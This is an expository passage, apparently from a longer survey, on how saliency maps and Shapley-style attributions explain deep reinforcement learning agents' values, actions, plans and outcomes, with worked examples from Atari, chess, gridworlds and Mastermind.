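Games contain a lot of redundant information. In Pong, the computer-controlled opponent constantly follows the ball, so the height of its paddle reveals the height of the ball. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that agents trained with PPO exploit this. Maps of the agents' decisions looked sensible, but when the researchers made the opponent invisible without changing how it played, the agents could no longer even catch the ball.

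*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports that the maps of these agents highlight the ball and both paddles. The agent uses the opponent's paddle to work out where the ball is, but a human viewer who sees the three objects highlighted assumes that it uses them as a good player would. So when two inputs carry the same information, an occlusion map can mislead by omitting both, or by showing both without indicating that the agent would fail if it lost one of them.

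An older Pong result may be a case of disappearance. When the ball was on its way to the agent, the maps by Greydanus and colleagues highlighted almost nothing except the agent's own paddle, "not even the ball". They explained this by the game being deterministic, so that the agent has little need to look at each frame. The network may instead have inferred the ball's position from other information. The method blurs the ball only in the current frame, so the network still has its memory of earlier frames and can see the opponent's paddle. Blurring the ball over several frames, along with the opponent's paddle, would help to tell the two explanations apart.

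### Changing the game instead of the picture

Maps like these make it easy to come up with explanations of what an agent is doing. To see how often researchers tested such explanations, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers on deep reinforcement learning. They found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, and these made 46 claims in total. Eight of the claims came from Greydanus and colleagues, including the one about the critic anticipating a reward. Another was Wang and colleagues' interpretation of the Enduro maps, described in the previous section.

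According to all 46 claims, the bright areas showed what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence. For one, the evidence was just more maps from more games. The experiments for the other two altered the picture, for instance by adding a pellet next to a path that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had followed in training. The agent ignored the pellet and repeated its old moves, which supported the claim that it had memorised them.

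Some of the claims could hardly be tested. One said that a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear what experiment could disprove this. Atrey and colleagues recommend that researchers state which objects are salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour should result.

The survey shows that nobody had tested 43 of the 46 claims. This doesn't mean the claims were wrong. Atrey and colleagues did not test them either, but formed three hypotheses of their own from watching maps, one of them a version of the popular claim about Breakout tunnels. They tested these with ToyBox, a set of rewritten Atari games in which a researcher can set the position of every object. Blurring changes only the picture, whereas ToyBox changes the game and then draws the correct picture for it.

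They used A2C, a close relative of A3C, to train one agent for each of two games. They made gradient maps, blur maps, and object maps, which are made by painting over a whole object in the background colour. Their results supported none of the three hypotheses.

The hypothesis was that the agent playing Breakout recognises a partly dug tunnel and aims the ball at it. If so, the tunnel should stay bright in the saliency map wherever it is. Atrey and colleagues tested this by mirroring the wall of bricks from left to right, both alone and together with the ball and paddle, and by sliding the wall sideways in steps. The brightness did not follow the tunnel. It weakened when the wall moved left and grew stronger when the wall moved right, and moving the ball and paddle to the far left did not restore the pattern.

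This refutes the general claim that the agent aims at tunnels, but it does not show that the original map was inaccurate. An agent that always digs in the same place has seen only that tunnel, and its network may respond only to a gap there. If so, the map was right about the pixels, and the mistake was to describe them with a human concept that covers every tunnel.

**The Amidar score.** Amidar is a maze game in which the player has to cover all the paths while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as bright on the maps as the player's own figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues changed the display in four ways:

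- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps
- replacing it with a random number every 5 to 20 steps
- freezing it for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and counting down

The agent's rewards fell by varying amounts, most when the displayed score jumped around, and often because the agent died early. Yet the score stayed about equally bright in the maps. Across the alterations, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness ranged from 0.04 to 0.27 in the object maps and from −0.10 to −0.02 in the blur maps.

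The score evidently mattered to the agent, since altering it did harm. But the brightness of the maps did not show which alterations would be harmful. Freezing the score and making it jump randomly produced similar maps but had very different consequences.

Over 1,000 frames of Amidar, the object maps showed no consistent relation between an enemy's brightness and its distance from the player. Nearby enemies had seemed brighter than distant ones, which suggested that the agent had learned to notice approaching danger. When the researchers moved the five enemies closer or further away, the correlations were between −0.06 and 0.04.

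The blur maps are more informative than the paper's summary of them. When the researchers only observed the game, all five enemies were somewhat brighter on the maps when closer, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies themselves, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13 and differed in sign. Observation alone showed a weak but consistent pattern, but it would have been wrong to conclude that distance caused it.

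Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are an *exploratory* tool and not an explanatory one. A map is a reasonable source of hypotheses, but testing them takes an experiment. Three hypotheses and two agents are too small a sample to show how often such readings fail in general. The recommendation does not depend on that rate, because a reader with only the map can't tell a correct interpretation from a wrong one.

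### Games built for testing

ToyBox covered only a few games. Blüml and colleagues later built HackAtari, which alters the memory of the original Atari games while they run and offers more than 224 variations of 33 games. Most variations make the game easier, for example by stopping all the traffic on a road the player has to cross.

The tests use easier games because an agent that fails at a harder game may simply not be good enough, while one that fails at an easier game was probably relying on something other than what the game requires. People who had practised for 10 to 15 minutes did better on the changed version in 13 of the 15 games. IMPALA, the most robust of the agents that play from pixels, lost more than half of its performance in 10 of them.

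*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) goes further by rewriting more than 45 of the games from scratch, so that a researcher can move a ladder, change the rewards or relocate an object between two steps of play. A PPO agent can train on 100 million steps in under an hour on one graphics processor. When agents trained on 15 unmodified games were tested on altered versions, their performance rarely improved.

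These tests concern the policy because they measure how well the agent plays. The same tools would work just as well for a value estimate. An analyst could delete an alien from the game's state, redraw the frame and run the critic on it. The change in the estimate would show whether the alien as a whole had raised or lowered it, and the critic's input would be a frame drawn by the game. Redundant causes would still show no effect unless the analyst deleted them together.

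Covering part of what the agent sees tests an attribution only indirectly. A direct test needs a system whose workings are completely known, so that the attribution can be compared with a correct answer. In June 2026, researchers published two differentiable reimplementations of the Atari console that could serve as such a system.

A console normally has no useful gradients because it works in discrete steps, such as looking up a number in memory or jumping to another instruction if a condition holds. The rewritten versions compute exactly what the original does in the forward pass. In the backward pass, they use the slope of a smooth approximation wherever the original has no slope. Both versions matched the reference emulator on all 64 games tested, in every byte of memory and every pixel on the screen.

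The researchers tested this on Space Invaders, where pushing the joystick right moves the player's cannon to the right. The naive gradient of the picture with respect to the joystick was exactly zero, wrongly implying that the joystick has no effect on the screen. This happened because the console stores the cannon's position as a whole number, which has no slope. When the researchers blended smoothly between neighbouring positions, all of the gradient for pushing right fell on the cannon. Tracing the cannon's movement back to the joystick gave +35.7 for right, −35.7 for left and 0 for up and down.

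So far this is only a demonstration that compares two ways of taking a gradient. It does not benchmark occlusion, Shapley values and integrated gradients against each other, and it includes no trained agent. The known answer also covers only the console. The workings of a critic that takes the console's screen as input are still unknown, so a test of value attributions would also need a critic whose workings are known.

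### Following the maps through training

Most saliency maps are still made from a few frames and a fully trained agent. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents withstand deliberately misleading inputs, compares occlusion maps of four agents on the 20th frame of one episode. The maps measure changes in the policy's action, not in a value estimate. They are suggestive, but one frame is not enough to tell whether a difference between two agents is typical.

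Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the single picture with a measurement they could repeat throughout training. They took a fixed set of 50 frames and marked the pixels belonging to each object, such as the ball, paddle, bricks or score. They calculated a saliency map for each frame, added up the saliency within each object, and averaged the totals over the frames. Because the frames stay the same, any change in the result must come from the network's weights.

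Their main method was *layer-wise relevance propagation*, not occlusion. It passes the network's output back layer by layer, keeping the total the same. They repeated the key comparisons with gradients and with blurring, and the main findings held.

They applied this to four learning algorithms: A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN, a version of DQN that predicts the whole distribution of returns. In Breakout, all four began in the same way. The share of the bricks and the score fell and the share of the ball and paddle rose, before the agents' results had noticeably improved. Later the algorithms diverged:

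| Breakout | DQN and QR-DQN | A2C and PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Share of saliency on the bricks, late in training | about 60% | about 20% |
| Performance after the bricks change colour | almost complete collapse | about the same |
| Performance after the score display and the wall above change colour | about the same | about the same |

This result is stronger evidence than the maps alone, because an intervention on the game confirmed the weakness they suggested. The weakness did not show in the agents' normal-game scores, where QR-DQN, A2C and PPO all earned around 400 points and only DQN lagged, at around 200.

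We can learn quite a lot from these results about the value estimates of DQN and QR-DQN, because their outputs are estimates of return and the agent acts on them. For A2C and PPO, the researchers traced saliency from the last hidden layer that the actor and critic share, so the 20% figure isn't specific to the critic. The colour test also measured points earned, and a critic could badly misjudge a wall of recoloured bricks without any loss of points, because the actor chooses the actions.

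Beylier and colleagues also built their own versions of Pong to see how rewards shape the maps, including one with a second ball that gave no reward. Saliency concentrated on the rewarded ball, but some remained on the worthless one. When 20 trained agents had to choose between the balls in 100 trials each, they mostly chose the one with more saliency but sometimes played the worthless ball. Swapping the balls' colours did not change these preferences. Saliency on an object can thus reflect a real habit of the agent, even when the object has never earned it a reward.

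Another experiment tested redundancy. A simulated arm had to press whichever of four buttons matched a colour on a display. When the buttons stayed in fixed places, the agent could find them from its own joint positions, and it relied more on these than on vision. Randomly moving the buttons during training significantly raised the share of saliency on them. The buttons were equally necessary to the task in both versions, and their share was low in the fixed version only because the agent had another way to locate them.

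## Why one action or plan is rated above another

When all actions have similar Q-values, as in Seaquest, an attribution of one action's Q-value mostly explains how good the state is and can hide why the agent chose one action over another.

Suppose an agent can go left or right and has two inputs, *health* and *coin*:

Q(left) = 50 × health + 3 × coin

Q(right) = 50 × health + 1

Both inputs are 1 in the current state and 0 in the baseline. The agent goes left, because 53 is more than 51.

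| | Q(left) | Q(right) | Q(left) − Q(right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output at the baseline | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Output in the current state | 53 | 51 | 2 |
| **Share of health** | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| **Share of coin** | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The agent prefers left only because of the coin. Health has by far the largest share in Q(left), but it raises both Q-values by the same amount, so it can't explain the preference. The coin's share is 3, although left is only 2 better than right, because without the coin the agent would prefer right by 1.

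Existing methods are enough to compute the last column. Shapley values and integrated gradients are linear, so an analyst can attribute each Q-value separately and subtract, provided that both use the same baseline. The result equals the attribution of the difference between the Q-values, and whatever the two attributions have in common cancels. This also works for plain gradients and signed occlusion scores, but not for scores that square the change in output.

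The analyst still has to choose which alternative to compare against. If there is a third action, staying put, with Q(stay) = 20 × health, then comparing left with staying put gives health 30 and the coin 3, so health is the main reason for preferring left. Comparing left with the average of all three actions gives health 10 and the coin 2. Health ranks first in that comparison because the average includes staying put, which was never a serious option, so the second-best action is usually the more useful comparison.

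*Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) also argues that attributing one Q-value does not explain why the agent preferred that action to the others. Its test matches each input feature to the action whose Q-value gets the most credit from that feature, then takes a vote among the features near the agent. The *agreement* score is the fraction of states in which the vote picks the action the agent actually takes. On Atari games, occlusion-style attributions did better than the other kinds. However, the researchers decide what counts as near, using distance in Pac-Man and the number of bricks in the way in Breakout, so a high score partly reflects their knowledge of the game.

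### SARFA

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) introduces SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), which builds the comparison between actions into occlusion. In one of the paper's chess examples, White moves a bishop to b6 and traps Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in this, but removing it lowers the Q-value of every move. A map based on changes in the value estimate, or in the Q-value of the chosen move, therefore highlights White's queen.

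SARFA removes one feature at a time, such as a chess piece or a patch of pixels, and scores it as follows:

1. Convert the Q-values into positive numbers that sum to 1, using P(a) = exp(Q(a)) / Σ exp(Q). Let Δp be the amount by which P falls for the chosen action when the feature is gone.
2. Leave out the chosen action and convert the remaining Q-values in the same way, with and without the feature. Let D be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two results, a measure of difference that is 0 when they are identical. Then K = 1/(1 + D).
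3. The score is the harmonic mean of the two numbers, S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp), which is low if either of them is low.

Δp measures *specificity*. Removing White's queen worsens all moves about equally, so Δp and the score are both close to 0. K measures *relevance*. Removing a black pawn on c6 improves another move, bishop to b4, but leaves the Q-value of the chosen move unchanged. This changes the relative values of the other moves, which lowers K and therefore the pawn's score.

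In the example with health and the coin, removing health changes the Q-values from 53 and 51 to 3 and 1. P(left) stays at 0.88, so health scores 0. Removing the coin changes the Q-values to 50 and 51, and P(left) drops to 0.27. With only one other action, K is always 1, so the coin scores 0.76. SARFA therefore identifies the coin as the reason, as does the attribution of the difference in Q-values.

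The size of the score means little, though, because the exponential formula depends on the units of the Q-values. If the designer divided every reward by ten, the coin's score would drop to 0.14, but the agent would still go left in this state because it always takes the action with the highest Q-value.

SARFA's choice to play down the pawn is also debatable. If the pawn makes bishop to b4 a bad move, it helps explain why b6 is rated above b4, and an attribution of the difference between the two Q-values would credit it. SARFA's maps show what supports the chosen move and tend to leave out what counts against the alternatives.

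Puri and colleagues tested the maps on 40 chess players with ratings between 1600 and 2000, who tried to solve 15 puzzles. Each puzzle came with no map or with a map from one of three methods:

| Map shown to the player | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 78 seconds |
| SARFA | 72% | 67 seconds |
| Changes in the value estimate and the policy, as used by Greydanus and colleagues | 41% | 71 seconds |
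| Change in the chosen move's Q-value | 25% | 102 seconds |

The two older kinds of map, though meant to help people understand a position, hurt more than they helped. In a second test, three experts marked the important pieces in each of 100 puzzles. SARFA matched their choices better than the older methods, scoring 0.92, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

These tests show that SARFA finds the pieces that strong players consider important, but they are weaker evidence about what the agent computes. An agent might choose the right move for reasons that no expert would give. The chess agent, Stockfish 10, also did not learn by reinforcement. It searches ahead and rates positions with a heuristic formula. For Go and three Atari games, Puri and colleagues offer only example pictures.

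### Counterfactual Shapley Values

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, apply the Shapley formula to the gap between the best action a\* and some other action a. Their characteristic function is

v(C) = Q_C(s, a\*) − Q_C(s, a)

where Q_C is the Q-value for an agent that observes only the features in C. They call the results Counterfactual Shapley Values, because they compare the agent's choice with one it did not make. A second version averages the gap over all the non-optimal actions.

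One test uses a three-by-three grid where moving right is always best. In the top-left square, the ordinary Shapley values for moving right are 3.2 for the row and 7.8 for the column. For the second-best action, they are 3.2 and 5.8. The counterfactual values are 0 for the row and 2 for the column, correctly attributing the whole preference for moving right to the column. By linearity, they equal the differences between the ordinary values, 3.2 − 3.2 = 0 and 7.8 − 5.8 = 2.

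Shi and colleagues train a separate policy for every subset of the features instead of filling in substitutes for the missing ones, so a task with four features requires 16 policies. The results measure how useful a feature is to agents that learn with or without it, which may differ from how one particular trained agent uses it.

Some of the published attributions can't be right. In one state of Taxi, a game about driving a passenger to a destination, the passenger is on board at the destination, so dropping off is the best action. The four features' attributions for dropping off rather than making one of the driving moves are −3.9, −1.9, −0.3 and 0.2, which sum to −5.9. By completeness, the sum should equal Q(drop off) − Q(drive), because the paper sets the value of knowing no features to 0. That difference can't be negative when dropping off is best. Perhaps some of the separately trained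 policies had not learned accurate Q-values. An analyst explaining an existing agent can avoid the problem by attributing that agent's own Q-values for the two actions and subtracting one attribution from the other.

### Which maps suit states and which suit actions

A large comparison of occlusion-style methods confirms that explaining a state and explaining an action are separate jobs. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, trained a deep Q-network on each of four Atari games. The agents were good at Breakout and Space Invaders and poor at Pac-Man and Frostbite. The researchers compared five methods on 1,000 states per game:

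- **Occlusion Sensitivity** covers one square patch at a time with a plain colour and records the Q-value of the chosen action.
- **Noise Sensitivity** is the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues.
- **RISE** covers random parts of the screen many times and gives each pixel the average Q-value from the runs in which it stayed visible.
- **LIME** divides the screen into irregular patches, covers random combinations of them, and fits a simple model to the results.
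- **SARFA** uses the formula above.

The first test checked whether the maps depend on what the network has learned. The researchers replaced the network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output backwards. A map that hardly changes cannot reflect what the network learned. Most of the methods passed, but the blurring maps changed little when the output layer became random, because their formula adds up the changes in all the outputs. When the researchers used only the change for the chosen action, the maps depended much more on the weights.

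The second test measured faithfulness, or how well a map matches what the network computes. It started with a fully covered screen and uncovered 84 pixels (about 1.2%) at a time, beginning with those the map ranked highest. The better the map, the faster the network's output recovers and the larger the area under the recovery curve. Huber and colleagues measured two outputs: the Q-value of the chosen action, which mostly reflects the value of the state, and its advantage, which does not.

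These are the average areas when the covered pixels are black. Only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Game and output | Occlusion Sensitivity | Blurring | RISE | LIME (best of 3 versions) | SARFA | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, Q-value | 3.08 | 0.66 | 1.01 | 2.83 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Frostbite, Q-value | 5.65 | 0.58 | 2.40 | 5.12 | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Space Invaders, Q-value | 1.01 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 1.11 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
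| Breakout, Q-value | 3.16 | 3.04 | 3.39 | 7.48 | 1.97 | 2.13 |
| Pac-Man, advantage | 1.23 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 1.70 | 0.06 |
| Frostbite, advantage | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 1.22 | 0.16 |
| Space Invaders, advantage | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Breakout, advantage | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.07 |

SARFA had the highest area for the advantage in three of the four games, but was well behind the leaders for the Q-value in all four. In the fourth game, Breakout, LIME had the highest area for both outputs. When the covered pixels had random colours instead, RISE was best for the Q-value in three of the four games. Huber and colleagues conclude that SARFA suits action-values, while Occlusion Sensitivity and RISE suit state-values.

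The researchers examined SARFA maps and found none that highlighted the in-game score, though all the other methods regularly highlighted it. The score is a good indicator of the state's value, but it rarely favours one joystick movement over another, so both kinds of map can be right. *TDHook* (2025), a paper on a software library for interpreting neural networks, contains a similar contrast from chess. A gradient map of the best move gives positive credit to a rook and a bishop, while a map of the estimated chance of winning from the same position also gives high credit to the opponent's queen, which a knight can capture.

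The ranking of the methods is less certain than the difference between states and actions. With random colours, every method did poorly on the advantage, and in Frostbite and Space Invaders a random map beat them all. The researchers then covered the screen with grey patches for Occlusion Sensitivity and blurred it for SARFA. With these changes, Occlusion Sensitivity had the best Q-value results in three games and SARFA had the best advantage results in two, but both fell to about the level of a random map when tested with black pixels. A good result therefore depends on covering the screen in a similar way when making the map and when testing it.

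### Splitting a Q-value by kind of reward

The preference for left over right also has an explanation that involves no input features at all: one action leads to more of some reward. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, take this approach. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a small rocket, the reward is already a sum of parts. There is a penalty for crashing, a bonus for landing, a cost for fuel, and several *shaping rewards*, which are extra signals that make learning easier, such as a reward for getting closer to the landing pad. The agent learns a separate Q-value for each part c, and these add up to the total:

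Q(s,a) = Σ Q_c(s,a)

Subtracting the parts for one action from the parts for another gives a list of advantages and disadvantages. If the list is long, Juozapaitis and colleagues report the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Suppose firing the engine beats doing nothing by 6 on speed, 3 on distance and 1 on angle, but loses by 4 on fuel. They would report only the speed advantage, because 6 is more than 4.

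The parts of a Q-value must all be calculated for the same future behaviour. In the method that Juozapaitis and colleagues recommend, each part is updated towards r_c + γQ_c(s′,a⁺), where a⁺ is the action with the highest *total* Q-value in the next state. An earlier method, HRA, updates each part using the next action that is best for that part alone. On a small grid with cliffs, gold and treasure, the HRA agent stood just below the treasure and kept walking into a wall. Taking the treasure would have ended the game, and the agent's Q-value for gold included gold it could still fetch later. The total Q-value for walking into the wall therefore counted both the gold and the treasure, so the agent never collected either.

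In that small grid, the correct value of every part can be calculated, and the recommended method came very close to it. Few input attributions are ever tested this directly. No such check was possible in Lunar Lander, but the split still helped to find faults there. Near the landing pad, the agent's choices depended almost entirely on the shaping rewards for speed and distance, and hardly at all on crashing or landing. For the HRA agent, some parts that could only be penalties had large positive Q-values. The researchers traced this to the optimiser, the routine that adjusts the network's weights.

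Reward decomposition requires a reward with meaningful parts and an agent trained to estimate a separate value for each. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the approach to a broad class of actor-critic agents. Reward decomposition does not show which input features are responsible, but an analyst can find them by attributing each Q_c to the features. By linearity, a feature's attributions across the Q_c sum to its attribution for the total Q-value.

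### Splitting a Q-value by time

The same total can also conceal when the rewards arrive. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, give the example of a drone that can fly up to a treasure worth 4 or down past four coins worth 1 each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down. Split by time step, they are:

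- up: 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26
- down: 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81

The undiscounted rewards are equal, and the drone prefers down only because the coins come sooner.

To get such a split from a deep Q-network, Towers and colleagues give it one output for each of the next N rewards and one more for all later rewards. The outputs add up to the ordinary Q-value. They retrained existing agents this way on three Atari games, with little effect on performance. The explanations therefore describe the retrained agents, whose Q-values were close to those of the original agents.

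Each future reward is a separate output, so it can have its own attribution. In one Breakout frame, a gradient-based map for the next reward was brightest on the ball, while the map for the reward 40 steps ahead put more weight on the bricks. In Seaquest, the researchers compared firing with doing nothing. The predicted reward came earlier for firing, and after that the predictions were the same, so the difference in Q-value came mostly from shooting now rather than a moment later.

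Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, do something similar for any outcome a user cares about, including the probability of an event at each future step. They also limit how much of the value an explanation covering the first H steps can leave out, which is at most γᴴ/(1 − γ) if rewards lie between −1 and 1. With γ = 0.99, the largest possible value is 100, and this limit is about 37 after 100 steps and falls below 1 after around 460.

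### Attributing the score of a plan

Some agents compare whole plans before acting, using a *world model*, a network that predicts what each action would lead to. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes the usual way to score them: a reward predictor and a value function rate the imagined sequence. For a plan of two actions the score is

score = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²V(s₂)

where s₂ is the predicted final state. With rewards of 1 and 1, γ = 0.9 and a final value estimate of 20, the score is 1 + 0.9 + 16.2 = 18.1.

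This formula splits the score exactly by time step, but about 90% of the score comes from the final estimate, a single number that the split doesn't explain. Some planners, such as the one in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), score a plan only by a cost computed from the last predicted state, so a split by time would assign the whole score to the last step.

As with actions, it helps to compare two plans. Suppose a rival plan has rewards of 0 and 3 and a final value of 18, for a score of 17.28. The first plan scores 0.82 higher, with +1 coming from the first step, −1.8 from the second and +1.62 from the final state. The rival's final state is a natural baseline for explaining the 1.62. With that baseline, the attributions of V add up to 20 − 18 = 2, and multiplying each by 0.81 gives its share of the 1.62.

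These shares belong to features of an imagined state, which in most world models is a list of internal numbers without obvious meanings. The imagined state may also be wrong. *VPFlow* (2026) trained world models to predict values instead of future states. Its agents reached their goals with lower value errors, despite much larger errors in the predicted states. For such a model, an attribution could correctly explain the score and still misrepresent what would happen in the world.

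The time at which a reward arrives also doesn't show which action earned it. Suppose a plan is to pick up a key and then open a door, which gives a reward of 10. Splitting the value by time gives all 10 to the second step. Shapley values over the actions would give 5 to each, as they did for the inputs of the "both needed" critic. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) uses Shapley values to divide credit among actions. It replaces some actions with the choices of a reference policy and simulates what would have happened. It explains returns that the agent actually obtained, but the same calculation could run inside a world model.

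No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have divided the score of an imagined plan among the features of a state. In the closest work, *Second Thoughts* (2026) scores a candidate plan as a whole, relative to the sequence of actions that the agent's own actor would choose. That sequence would also make a sensible baseline for an attribution. The method's predictions are partly random, so the same plan gets a somewhat different score each time. For exploration, it therefore compares the differences between action sequences with the variation from repeating a single one. A gap as small as 0.82 may be no larger than that variation, so an analyst should make the same check before attributing it.

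## Explaining predicted return is not explaining behaviour

The score of a plan and the output of a critic are both predictions of return. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues argued that the Shapley values of a value function bear no meaningful relation to an agent's behaviour or performance, so the shares of a predicted return assigned to each feature do not show the agent's reasons for acting or which features help it do well.

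### A policy that never changes

When the Shapley formula treats a feature as unknown, it averages V over the states that fit the known features. Each V in that average is still the expected return of an agent that sees every feature and follows its usual policy, so only the person predicting the return lacks the feature. An agent that could not see the feature would often choose different actions and collect a different return, but the formula does not measure this.

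Beechey and colleagues illustrate the problem with Tic-Tac-Toe. The agent plays X against a minimax opponent, so it can never win. A loss gives a reward of −1 and a draw gives 0. The agent plays perfectly, so every game ends in a draw and every state it visits has a value of 0.

In one tic-tac-toe position, the opponent will complete a line unless the agent marks the bottom-centre square. The opponent's two marks in that line are clearly the reason for the move. But the predicted return is 0 whichever squares are known, so all nine squares get a Shapley value of 0.

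The zero attributions are correct for the prediction, because every board the agent reaches leads to the same result and so no square helps predict it. Conversely, in Gridworld-A the y-coordinate gets a share of the value although hiding it would not change the agent's actions or return.

A trained critic would probably output values close to 0 rather than exactly 0, so its attributions would divide up small errors. A map that scales its colours to the largest attribution could make these errors look like a strong explanation.

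### Letting the agent act on partial information

The remedy is to change what the Shapley values divide. The 2025 framework by Beechey and colleagues distinguishes three targets:

- **Behaviour attribution** divides the probability of an action.
- **Outcome attribution** divides the return that the agent actually gets, on average.
- **Prediction attribution** divides the estimated return, as in the earlier sections.

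For behaviour, the characteristic function averages the policy over the states that fit the known features:

π_C(a|s) = Σ p(s′|C) × π(a|s′)

Of all the policies that see only the features in C, this one stays closest to the original, as measured by the average squared difference in action probabilities. Outcome attribution then puts this policy to work:

v(C) = the expected return from s if the agent follows π_C whenever it is in s, and its usual policy everywhere else

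Hiding features only in state s ensures that any change in return comes from the features of that state. With an accurate critic, outcome and prediction attribution both end at V(s) when every feature is known, but they start from different baselines. Prediction attribution starts from the average value of the states the agent visits, while outcome attribution starts from the return from s when the agent acts there without seeing any of its features.

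In a small example grid, the agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. The best route goes east from state 1 to state 2, then north through states 3 and 4 to the goal. The rewards are the same as in Gridworld-A, so state 1 is worth 6. The agent makes one in seven of its decisions in state 1, the only state where it goes east.

Suppose the agent is in state 1 and sees neither coordinate. It goes east with probability 1/7. Otherwise it tries to go north, stays in place and loses a point. On average it wastes six moves, so its return is 0. If it sees only the y-coordinate, state 1 looks the same as state 2. It then goes east a third of the time, wastes two moves on average and gets 4. If it sees only the x-coordinate, that is enough to identify state 1, and it gets the full 6. The outcome shares are therefore 4 for x and 2 for y.

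In state 2, where the agent should go north, the y-coordinate gets an outcome share of about −0.17. An agent that sees the y-coordinate without the x-coordinate is more likely to go east by mistake. Accurate but incomplete information can thus lower an agent's return.

The road-sign vehicle shows how the three targets can disagree. At the first junction, the left and right turns lead to the goal by routes of equal length. At the second, turning right takes the vehicle off the map and ends the episode. Direction and distance get equal shares, so each number in the table applies to both:

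| Share of each feature | First junction (vehicle turns right) | Second junction (vehicle turns left) |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: probability of the chosen turn | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Outcome: return obtained | 0 | +2.5 |
| Prediction: estimated return | −0.25 | +0.25 |

At the first junction, the sign determines the turn but does not affect the return. Seeing the sign predicts a lower return because the goal is still far away. Behaviour attribution would therefore also mislead someone who wanted to know which features help the vehicle do well.

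Attributing behaviour can produce a result similar to the Tic-Tac-Toe one. In an experiment in *ReShap*, an A2C agent playing Ms. Pac-Man always took the same action. The shares in its policy were negligible because the output never varied, which left no difference to divide among the features.

Outcome attribution requires an assumption about what the agent would do without some of its inputs. For example, if we assume the vehicle ignores distances and guesses whenever it cannot see the arrow, direction gets all 5 points at the second junction and distance gets none. Outcome attribution also requires the returns the agent would get if it acted differently, which usually means running the environment many times. A prediction attribution needs only the critic and a store of visited states.

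Outcome shares also do not explain why a feature helps or hurts. On a four-by-four Minesweeper board, some unopened squares that hid mines had negative outcome shares. Beechey and colleagues suspected that seeing a square as unopened made the agent more likely to open it, and the behaviour attributions for those squares were indeed positive. The three targets are therefore more useful together.

### One clue with opposite signs

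Attributions of the predicted return and of the outcome differ most sharply in the Mastermind game from the section on Shapley values. The hidden code is AB and the agent has guessed AA. The clue that one letter is correct and in the right place gets a large negative share of the predicted return but a large positive share of the outcome.

The simplest way to see why is to hide only this clue. The game would have ended after the guess AA if the code were AA, so the code must be AB, BA or BB. The clue is 0 for BB and 1 for AB or BA, so without it the chances are 1/3 for a clue of 0 and 2/3 for a clue of 1. The agent guesses BB after a clue of 0 and BA after a clue of 1.

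**Prediction.** As before, the state is worth 0 when the clue is 0 and −0.5 when the clue is 1. Someone who can't see the clue should predict 1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × (−0.5), or about −0.33.

An agent that can't see the clue guesses BB a third of the time. BB is certainly wrong in this state, so guessing it loses a point and leaves AB and BA equally likely, for an expected return of −1.5. Guessing BA gives −0.5 on average. The agent's expected return is therefore 1/3 × (−1.5) + 2/3 × (−0.5), or about −0.83.

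| | Clue hidden | Clue visible | Effect of the clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of guessing BA | 0.67 | 1 | +0.33 |
| Return the agent gets | −0.83 | −0.5 | +0.33 |
| Predicted return | −0.33 | −0.5 | −0.17 |

The full Shapley values average over every order in which the board's 16 features could become known, but the signs are the same.

Both signs are right because they come from different comparisons. Prediction attribution compares this state with other states the agent might have been in. Outcome attribution holds the state fixed and compares an agent that uses the clue with one that cannot. Similarly, a positive test for a treatable disease lowers the doctor's estimate of the patient's prospects, but the patient is better off if the doctor sees it. Removing the clue from the agent's input because its share is negative would make the agent worse.

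The relationship between the targets is different at other points in the game. Before the first guess, the empty bottom row has a positive share in the agent's action and a negative share in the predicted return, since the agent has no clues yet. Its share in the outcome is zero because all first guesses are equally good. Before the final guess, the earlier guesses and clues identify the code and have high shares in all three attributions.

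### What counts as good or bad news

The 2025 framework accepts prediction as a legitimate target alongside behaviour and performance, whereas the 2023 paper had presented value attributions mainly as a mistake. The newer position seems right. The objection is correct that value attributions don't explain behaviour or performance, but they do show which inputs raise or lower the critic's value estimate. An engineer needs that information to find out whether a faulty sensor is inflating the estimate.

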